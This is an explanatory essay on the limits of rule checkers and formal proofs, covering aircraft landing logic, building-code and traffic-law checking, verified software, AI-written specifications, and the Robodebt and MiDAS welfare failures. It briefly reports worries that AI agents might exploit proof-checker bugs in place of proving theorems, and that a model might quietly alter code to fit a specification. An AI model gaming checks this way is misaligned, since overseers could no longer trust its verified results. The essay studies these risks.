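A leg counted as compressed when it carried at least 6,300 kg. The two legs together needed to carry only about a fifth of the aircraft's weight.

Earlier flights had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as the airline's manual allowed. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. By then the wind had turned, and at touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The right leg touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. Because of the bank and the high speed, the left leg did not touch down firmly until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. During those nine seconds neither condition held, and the crew had no way to override the lock. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition,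 took about four seconds longer to start working. The aircraft could not stop in the remaining 1,275 m of wet runway.

The landing logic met its specification, so a checker that compared the two would have passed it. The error was in the specification, which treated "both legs compressed" as equivalent to "landed". The designers had good reason to be strict, because a looser condition would have increased the risk of the systems operating in the air.

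The commission ranked the crew's decisions first among the causes and the design second. The crew could have abandoned the landing, and their cockpit display showed the tailwind. In the terms of an engineering standard, they landed outside the assumptions behind the aircraft's normal stopping distance. The tower's wind data were out of date, which made this harder to notice. The aircraft had its own wind reading, but the landing logic did not use it. A checker can therefore miss a fact available to the system because nobody included it in the rule.

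### How much of a building code a program can check

*A Text Classification-Based Approach for Evaluating and Enhancing the Machine Interpretability* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) collects estimates from earlier studies of the share of building requirements that a program can check. The estimates were 14% of the requirements in South Korean design briefs, 19.7% of the clauses on fire safety in houses in England and Wales, 32.6% for the International Building Code and 47% for British healthcare buildings. The studies used different criteria, so the differences between these figures don't show which rules are clearer.

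Zheng and colleagues then trained a language model to sort the clauses of more than 150 Chinese codes by how easily a program could check them against a digital model of a building. The codes averaged 34.4% on a weighted score that counts an easy clause as 1, a harder one as a half and the rest as 0. A code with 20 easy clauses, 30 harder ones and 50 that no program could check would score 35%.

| Clause | What a checker needs | Score |
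|---|---|---|
| An enclosure wall should be at least 2 m high | The height recorded in the model | 1 |
| Safety exits should be at most 120 m apart | A calculation from their positions | 1 |
| Buildings should use natural ventilation | A definition of what counts as natural ventilation | 0.5 |
| Doors and windows should meet the requirements for use | A judgement about what people need | 0 |

The score probably understates how much a program can check. Definitions also count as 0, though they set no design requirements by themselves, and so do clauses about construction or maintenance.

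Some clauses are hard to turn into rules a program can check, for different reasons. Zhang and El-Gohary, in *Clustering-based Approach for Building Code Computability Analysis*, analysed 6,608 sentences from the International Building Code and its amendments. They note that existing systems struggle with complicated sentences and with requirements that inherently need human judgement. Better language models should help with complicated sentences. In a test by Zheng and colleagues on 1,004 sentences from a Chinese fire code, an older program interpreted 68% correctly. Excluding the sentences classed as too hard raised this only to 72% of the remaining 749, so about two-thirds of the errors were in sentences that a program should have been able to interpret. But no improvement in reading will find a specific test in "meet the requirements for use", because the clause doesn't contain one.

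### Automated permit checking

Language models can already write good checkers for some building rules. Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, took ten requirements based on codes of practice in Singapore and had AI agents plan, write and test a program to check each one. The agents revised each program until its results matched experts' judgments on a practice building. On a new set of building elements, the best version reached 97.6% accuracy, counting any element it overlooked as an error, and its model fees averaged $4.59 per rule. When models wrote the code without seeing the practice building, the average accuracy was 47%.

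The experts had done much of the encoding beforehand by turning each rule into an unambiguous series of decisions and labelling the examples. The $4.59 does not include their time. The accuracy figures are for the best-scoring version from each run, so a developer who had to choose a version without knowing the answers might get a somewhat worse one.

Even a simple rule left the agents with a choice. One rule requires a parking space to be at least 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long but doesn't specify how to measure it. If a designer draws and labels a bay as 2.5 m wide, then narrows it to 2.3 m without updating the label, a checker that reads the label will pass it. Measuring the drawn outline would catch this mistake, but it can miss a column that sticks 20 cm into another bay and leaves too little room for a car. Anand and colleagues compared four ways to measure a bay, and none handled the column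 correctly.

They argue that any fixed checker has this limit, because designers can draw the same physical layout in unlimited ways. Their programs can therefore return "manual check" as well as pass or fail. For instance, they refer a parking space 10 m long to a person, since it is more likely to be a drawing error than a real space. Someone could write another rule for the column, but the rules would still not cover the next unusual layout.

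Singapore's government has been similarly cautious. CORENET X's *Model Checker*, a tool for people submitting building plans, initially covers selected clauses, such as those on headroom and bicycle parking. When it reports a problem, the professional in charge must review the design and confirm that it complies. The *technological enablers* page of BCA, the country's building authority, describes the checker as a tool for "straightforward regulatory requirements", such as those about geometry and space.

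In the United States, Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reported that a new AI tool was 87% accurate at determining whether applications were complete and 92% accurate at assessing whether designs complied. Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits* (2026) reported that Everett was expanding a pilot of AI permitting by November 2026. Accuracy alone is a weak guide to safety. If 92% of the items in a set of plans comply, a tool that approves everything would be 92% accurate but miss every violation.

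Alnuzha and Bloch (2025) called a comprehensive automated checker "a distant goal" before the results from Singapore. Turning an interpreted rule into code now takes little work. Most of the work is in interpreting the rule and making sure that the drawings match the building.

### Machine-readable traffic law

Traffic law has fewer clauses than a building code, but the checker has to apply them to new scenes in real time. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that self-driving cars have repeatedly struggled to comply with traffic law, leading to violations, suspended licences and even fatal crashes. Which rules apply depends on the place and the situation. The paper uses a language model to identify the requirements for a given scene, guided by a learned taxonomy that links scenes to legal provisions. Without this guidance, the model can easily generate provisions that don't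 exist when searching a large body of law.

Other researchers translate the rules in advance. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates them in four steps into Prolog, the programming language whose notation the first version of the park bylaw used. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that researchers often start with one part, such as motorway driving.

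German law, for example, tells drivers to keep a distance from which they can generally stop even if the car in front brakes suddenly. A coder might write:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{behind}(c,f)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{recent-cut-in}(f,3)\ \rightarrow\ \text{gap}(c,f)\ge d\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", and the rule applies whenever car $c$ is behind car $f$, unless $f$ cut in during the last three seconds. The exception is sensible because a driver can't restore a safe gap instantly after another car cuts in. But the law specifies neither the three seconds nor the braking rates that determine $d$. The survey recommends that legal experts help validate such rules and that any added thresholds be legally defensible.

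*Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026) describes a project by two companies that turns traffic legislation into rules and continuously checks a vehicle's behaviour against them. The article is promotional and emphasises "deterministic evidence" of why the vehicle made each decision. Such evidence would be useful after a crash, but it depends on what the sensors reported. If a camera misses a temporary 30 km/h sign, the system will correctly apply the usual 50 km/h limit and record that the car obeyed the law.

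### Revision after failure

Engineers have long known that standards contain mistakes, and they rely on failures to find some of them. After the Warsaw accident, the commission recommended that Airbus study whether crews could use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency without meeting the software's conditions. It also asked for better weather information, landing distances in the manual that account for the higher approach speed, and aviation charts that mention the embankment. Most of these changes did not involve the landing software, so checking that software could not have prompted them.

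The January 1994 earthquake in the Northridge area of Los Angeles exposed a more direct failure of a standard. Many modern steel buildings there had a welded connection between beams and columns that the building code explicitly approved. Engineers expected the steel to bend in an earthquake without breaking, but over the following weeks and months they found cracks in the connections of many of these buildings. The code's assumption about welds had proved false, and that September an emergency change withdrew the approval. It replaced the prescriptive rule with a performance-based one, which required designers to show by tests or calculations that a connection could bend far enough.

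A specialist AI aligned to the 1993 code would have specified the welded connection and received a full score, and would have continued to do so for about eight months after the earthquake, while engineers were finding the cracks. Aligning it to "the code as amended" would have helped only from September. A system aligned to the goal of a safe building would have had a reason to stop earlier, but no rule checker could have given it a score for stopping.

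Standards bodies also issue new editions when no disaster has occurred. IEEE has expanded its 2022 standard on driving assumptions to cover additional scenarios and road users. A car that conformed to the 2022 edition may never have been checked against the behaviour of the road users added later, so its design could fail the new edition even if neither the car nor the road has changed.

Updating a checker is easier than updating a model trained on it. A firm can replace a rule overnight, though Fuchs and Amor (2021), in *NLP for Building Code Interpretation*, call keeping a digital standard up to date "a complex chore". Until someone retrains the model, it will still tend to produce designs that suited the old rule, but the firm can use the new checker to reject them.

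Revision also depends on people noticing problems in designs that passed. Engineers found the cracked connections by looking behind walls and ceilings in buildings that were still standing. A system whose only target is the current edition of the code has no reason to suggest such an inspection. Its developers could tell it to report passing designs that seem unsafe, but it would then need a standard of safety from outside the code.

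## What formal proofs have and have not guaranteed

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets its specification for every input the specification allows, whereas a program that checks a building tests only one design. Software checks each step of the proof. No other kind of checking gives a stronger guarantee, and engineers have used formal verification on real software long enough for it to have a track record.

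### Verification and validation

The specification of a piece of code usually has a precondition $P$, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition $Q$, which describes acceptable outputs. A proof of correctness shows that if $P$ holds before the code $C$ runs, $Q$ holds when it finishes. Logicians write this as $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$. The proof guarantees nothing if its assumptions fail.

Engineers distinguish verification, which asks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which asks whether the specification describes what people wanted. A proof can settle only the first question. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts numbers into ascending order, and writes this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker:

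```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{ b := []; }
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which requires that no number in the output come before a smaller one. The routine ignores its input and always returns an empty list. The checker accepts the routine because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. Running it once on 3, 1, 2 would reveal the problem.

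To fix this, the programmer has to require that each number appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Requiring only that both contain "the same numbers" can fail, because if that phrase ignores repeats, a routine that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes. A reasonable person could make both mistakes, even though sorting is one of the simplest tasks in programming.

### CompCert, distributed systems and seL4

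Some of the best early evidence for formal verification comes from compilers, which translate source code into machine code. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that its output behaves as the source program does, as long as the source program has a defined meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers.

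The testing tool Csmith generated random C programs that avoided the 191 kinds of operation the C standard leaves undefined, so each program had a single correct result. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was almost certainly wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

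In CompCert, the mistranslations came from code that the proof did not cover. Six bugs were in an unverified part that processes the source code before the verified translation begins. One of them made a program evaluate −1 as greater than 1. Another two bugs came from CompCert's mathematical model of a processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, though a later tool caught the bad code. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent on testing, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations. CompCert optimises code less aggressively than its main rivals, which leaves less room for mistakes, but all the other compilers had bugs in their versions of the stage that CompCert's developers had verified.

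*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several machines. It found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols the machines use to coordinate. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs, which unverified systems often have.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
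|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A line break in a client's request made the server run a second command |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal to the tool could make it accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | Removing the protection against duplicate requests did not break the proof |

Most of the connecting code failed because an assumption about its environment was false. One system relied on the network never losing or repeating a message, but sent its messages by a method that could do both.

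The missing protection against duplicates is closer to the sorting example. If a client asks a server to add £50 to an account and the network delivers the request twice, the server should add £50 only once. The IronFleet system had this protection, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines of code, and the checker still accepted the system. IronFleet's developers replied that they had proved linearizability, which as they understood it did not include this guarantee, so experts had interpreted the same technical term differently.

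The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small sample. But the researchers found gaps in specifications by breaking the code on purpose and checking whether the proof failed, and this method is useful well beyond those systems. A tax firm could test its rule checker the same way by putting errors into lawful returns and counting how many the checker misses.

The longest record belongs to seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires. The team completed the proof in 2009 and later extended it to the machine code and to security properties, such as preventing programs from changing data without permission.

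seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code (for one family of processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that programs can't read each other's secrets doesn't cover timing channels, through which one program learns about another from how long operations take.

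According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, but people have found small defects in every class of unverified code. The verified code's record is partly true by definition, because the code can't depart from its specification if the proof and its assumptions are sound. But a flaw in the proof software or in the formal account of C could have let a defect through, and apparently none has in more than 15 years of use.

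The developers still test the kernel's verified code, partly to see whether it does what they intended. On its archival page *The Proof*, the research group Trustworthy Systems warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

### A proof of 17 million lines

Large formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The line counts exaggerate the difference in scale because AI writes longer proofs than necessary. Another AI-written proof shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

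On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that

$$\zeta(s)=0 \ \text{ and } \ s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\ \Rightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, before anyone could have read it all.

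Experts vetted the statement of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people successfully compiled the proof's code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately found that the result depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

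Using several checkers made sense because, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026. These included bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to accept every proof. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving its theorem, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including Breitner's, come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

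Because the proof was checked so thoroughly, any remaining error was most likely to be in the statement, and statements are much easier to get right in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since the nineteenth century. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal version before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make it easier to prove. The hypothesis also requires no assumptions about networks, weather or people.

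Other mathematical statements are harder to get right. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false: $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\ge 3$. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. People would soon notice this mistake because they couldn't prove the statement.

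A formal statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because its proof succeeds. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest point. The theorem requires a single point $x$ where the function is at least as high as it is at every point $y$. Swapping the quantifiers gives a statement that only requires such an $x$ for each $y$ separately, which is trivially true because $x$ can be $y$ itself.

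Long definitions make such errors harder to spot. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. An encoded tax or building code would probably be closer in length to these definitions than to a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Xena also reports that for about 38 of the 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

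### When AI writes the specification

People often ask AI to write a program, its specification and its proof together. A proof checker can then accept most of the programs without showing that they give the right answers. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny. On a set of short coding tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the samples. But 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition, so the checker had established, for example, that the program would finish, but not that its answer would be right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

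The example in the model's prompt had no postcondition either, so these figures don't show that the model was bad at writing specifications. Vempaty and colleagues also note that a postcondition can be good without referring to a separate definition. But anyone who read only "99.1% verified" would badly misjudge what the proofs covered. In the researchers' own system, every verified program had to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of these programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.8% failed on another.

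*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined what such specifications mean, using 13,716 AI-written files for 762 tasks. Of the files the checker accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a flag: whether the specification was vacuous, whether it handled sample inputs and outputs correctly, and whether it matched a reference specification.

In one task, a function had to return a shortest list from a collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the right answer is [3]. The AI-written specification required a list of the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so it would also allow [9].

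The 42.3% probably understates how many specifications were right, because the comparison didn't count matches that the software failed to prove. Some of the references were also doubtful, which makes it harder to test AI-written rules against them. Wang and colleagues selected 61 references for review and judged that 36 might be defective.

Not every study finds this pattern. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), 92% of the pre- and postconditions preserved the intended behaviour, but only 31.4% of attempts passed the proof checker. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), two models working together solved 98.2% of 110 Dafny problems. Ordinary test cases with known answers exposed weak postconditions, including some that had passed the checker.

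Although tests cover fewer inputs than proofs, they are a good way to check specifications, because a person who cannot write a correct postcondition for sorting still knows how 3, 1, 2 should be sorted. A proof can also miss its purpose if the model quietly changes the code to fit the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that existing methods for generating specifications don't check for this.

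Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but their examples support it. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a database, it returned essentially the model from the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

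*FaithformBench* (2026) gives another example, which starts with the deliberately wrong inference that if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$. The right answer is $9\times5=45$. An AI tool translated the inference into Lean but made $x$ a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, so the premise is never true and the false conclusion can be proved from it.

AI can help review specifications as well as write them. But in tests that Tolmach and Klaus describe, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications AI had written. The tasks, like those in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), came from programming contests, where problem statements are usually precise and test cases are available. Better models should miss fewer faults.

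### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious use of proof, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

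Suppose an AI system manages a reservoir. The water is 46 m deep, and the dam overflows at 50 m. In the system's world model, rain can add at most 3 m in a day, and the specification requires the depth to stay below 50 m. If the system plans to release no water today, the depth will reach at most 49 m according to the model, so the checker approves the plan. If a storm then adds 5 m, the dam overflows, even though the proof was correct.

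The same thing can happen with a probability. Let $\varepsilon$ be the limit on the risk of harm that the proof establishes when the world model is right, and let $\delta$ be the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

$$P(\text{harm})\le \varepsilon+\delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is one in a thousand, the overall limit is about one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from $\delta$, which nobody can prove, so a better proof can't reduce it much.

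Critics such as Andrew Dickson, who published a detailed objection in 2024, think this defeats the approach for the dangers people worry about most. A proof is about symbols, and its conclusions apply to the world only if the symbols describe the world accurately. To prove that a DNA-making machine will never produce a dangerous virus, for instance, someone would need a model that predicts what any DNA sequence could do in a human body, and biologists have nothing close to one.

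Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious enough. If the reservoir's designers allowed for storms that add 6 m, the system would have to release more than 2 m of water in advance. This is safer, but it wastes water on most days. Designers can also monitor the world model while the system runs. If the water rises faster than 3 m a day, a simpler backup system can open the gates, provided they can release water fast enough.

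Engineers can also shrink the part of a system that people have to trust. The seL4 team originally had to assume that the compiler worked. Once the proof reached the machine code, a compiler error that changed the kernel's behaviour would make the proof fail, so people no longer had to rely on the compiler. When engineers verify a larger system, the specifications of its internal parts become steps in the proof, and people only need to review the outermost specification. For a tax assistant, however, people would still have to review a specification that includes tax law.

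The replies are convincing for software and for narrow physical systems that engineers have measured for decades. They don't help much with the DNA machine, because nobody knows how conservative a model of the human body would have to be, and a conservative enough rule might forbid nearly everything.

### Proofs about neural networks

The proofs so far were about ordinary code or mathematics. It is also possible to prove things about a neural network, since a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. Take a tiny network with two units:

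$$y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1).$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ is between 0 and 2. A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method ignores that both units depend on the same $x$.

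An exact method considers each combination of on and off units separately. When $x$ is below 1, the second unit is off and $y=x$. When $x$ is above 1, both are on and $y=x-(x-1)=1$. So $y$ never exceeds 1. But $n$ units can produce up to $2^n$ cases, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 units, so practical methods have to rule out huge numbers of cases at once.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a formal proof method on experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 units and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. They verified, for example, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

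Researchers have since verified larger networks, often for local robustness. They prove that changing the pixels of a given image by less than a set amount each cannot alter the network's answer. The proof covers only that image and changes within that limit. It doesn't show that the original answer was right, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still be provably robust.

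Language models are vastly larger, and the properties to be proved are also harder to define. "Near and approaching from the left" corresponds to a range of values for five numbers, but nobody can similarly define "unlawful tax advice" as a set of possible texts, so there is no formula to prove. A bank has a better chance of proving something about a small network that scores loan applications from a few numbers. It could try to prove, for example, that more debt never raises an applicant's score if everything else stays the same.

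For many purposes, though, nobody needs to prove anything about the network. The Lean checks established that Alpöge's proof was correct without establishing anything about Claude. The same approach can work for a specialist system if its outputs are easy to check. Even if nobody understands how a model chose a set of option prices, a short program can test them for arbitrage before a dealer quotes them. A program might also confirm the deadline and the arithmetic in a letter of legal advice, but a lawyer would still have to read the rest.

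## What automated regulatory compliance has shown

Governments have long let programs apply encoded rules to people's taxes and benefits without a lawyer reading each result. Two of these programs, one in Australia and one in Michigan, failed badly, and inquiries, audits and court cases established what had gone wrong. Neither program used a language model or learned from human feedback. In both, outputs that conformed to the program's rules led to people being charged debts or accused of fraud.

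### Robodebt

Australia pays income support by the fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the government began a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover past overpayments. The tax office often had only a yearly total of what each employer had paid a person. A program compared this total with the income the person had declared to the welfare department. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the program divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and recalculated each payment, according to the Royal Commission overview reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). People who confirmed the total online could also get a debt, because nobody had warned them that the program would then average it.

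Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $100 that fortnight. (The real rates were different.) A student earns $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights and claims nothing. For the other 16 fortnights of the year, the student has no work and correctly claims the full $500. The employer reports $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight.

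| | Ten fortnights in work | 16 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,300 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit the student received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $300 |

The program calculates an overpayment of $200 in each of 16 fortnights, for a total of $3,200. The scheme's 10% penalty raises the debt to $3,520, even though the student's claims were correct all year. Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as the Royal Commission's expert witness explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

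Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If someone on the same benefit earns $200 in every other fortnight and declares nothing, the department overpays $50 each time, or $650 a year. Their income averages exactly $100 a fortnight, so the program calculates no debt.

Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment and asking employers for details. The new scheme started with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week. Pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so averaging was bound to decide many cases. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 of them and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

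The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. The law required the department to use a person's actual income in each fortnight, which an average does not prove. The government's own lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, and officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because an average was not evidence of a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not stop relying solely on averages until November 2019, when it was about to settle a Federal Court case.

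A model trained against the department's Robodebt program would have learned to issue the same debts, because the program did not contain the Social Security Act's rule. Supporters of formal axioms can fairly reply that Robodebt broke the rules of its field, and that a system aligned to the Act itself would never have issued these debts.

### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Those accused had to repay the benefits plus penalties of up to four times that amount.

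Michigan officials and judges later overturned most of its fraud findings, though the error rate depends on which cases they examined. The best-known figure, 93%, comes from a first review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the final review, which covered every fraud finding that nobody had appealed. For appealed findings, FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports the state Auditor General's figure.

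| Fraud findings | Share not upheld |
|---|---|
| First review, 22,427 cases | 93% |
| Final review, 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone | 85% |
| Final review, 22,589 cases that also went to an investigator | 44% |
| Appeals to a judge | 92% |

The percentages from the final review imply about 44,000 reversals. In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid someone who had not intended to commit fraud. A program can calculate an overpayment from wage and benefit records, but those records do not contain a person's intentions.

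Michigan made the same mistake as Australia. In one batch of cases that staff had helped to decide, 72% of the reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If someone earned $5,200 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, averaging makes it look as if they earned $400 every week, including the weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

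Other errors came from missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a claimant whose faxed form went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read, so the program treated the information as missing. Judges were pointing out such problems by spring 2014, more than a year before the agency stopped letting the computer decide alone. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) recounts that some people accused of fraud lost their homes or went bankrupt. About 3,000 of the accused shared a $20 million settlement in January 2024.

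### Calculators that work

Most Americans file tax returns calculated by software, which has produced no known errors on the scale of MiDAS. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) explains that this software is built around a tax engine, which takes information such as wages and family status and computes every line of the return by fixed rules. Companies have built only about a dozen of these engines. The tax authority has no engine of its own and publishes no answer key, so each company has to turn the official instructions into code by hand.

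The instructions specify many details that a sensible person might get wrong. For a single parent filing as head of household with a taxable income of $26,000 in 2024, applying the tax rates directly gives $2,789. But the instructions require anyone with a taxable income below $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792 for every income from $26,000 up to $26,050. The table's answer is correct because the tax authority requires it, and programmers don't have to interpret anything.

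The data also suit the rule, because a yearly income tax needs an employer's annual total. The student who earned $13,000 would owe the same tax whether the money came in ten fortnights or 26. Robodebt used a figure that was accurate for tax to assess a benefit that depends on income in each fortnight.

Finally, people can correct mistakes before they do harm. A taxpayer can read each line of the return before filing it, whereas Robodebt's notices did not explain how the program had calculated the debt. Anyone can read the rules as well as the result in OpenFisca, an open-source model of tax and benefit rules that began in the French government. Public calculators built on it estimate what a person could claim, but the benefits agency still decides. A wrong estimate might discourage someone from applying, but it doesn't create a debt.

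Calculators can still contain errors. Catala's developers, for example, found a bug in France's benefits software. But Bock and colleagues, whose company sells a tax engine, treat the engine's output as 100% correct and measure language models against it.

### Pairing a language model with a logic solver

A tax engine receives its facts as numbers in labelled boxes, but a chatbot answers in sentences, so several recent tools use a language model to translate the answer into logic and a symbolic solver to check it. Amazon made one such tool, Automated Reasoning checks, generally available in August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works.

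A language model first translates a company's written policy into a set of rules $M$, which people can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises $P$ and a conclusion $C$. If they disagree, the tool reports that the translation is ambiguous. Otherwise the solver tests whether

$$M\wedge P\models C,$$

which means that $C$ must be true whenever the rules and the premises are. If so, the answer is valid. If $C$ must be false, it is invalid. If $C$ could be either, the solver gives an example of each.

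In one example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. People over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to "the final expense". Visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents each. Each credit covers $1 of the fee, up to half the fee, but anyone who uses credits gets only 25% off. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough, and the chatbot incorrectly says no. The total is $35.75 without credits, but $35.34 with 15 credits. Using credits raises the fee to $38.13, but the 15 credits cover $15 of that and cost only $9, leaving $23.13 to pay in cash. The 10% tax is then added to the $32.13 spent. The solver found this combination, which two language models had missed.

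That result depends on the translation, though. The tool applied the tax to the $32.13 that the visitor spends. If the park taxes the full fee of $38.13, the total is $35.94 and the chatbot's "no" is correct. The solver does the arithmetic correctly in both cases, but it cannot determine what the park meant by "final expense".

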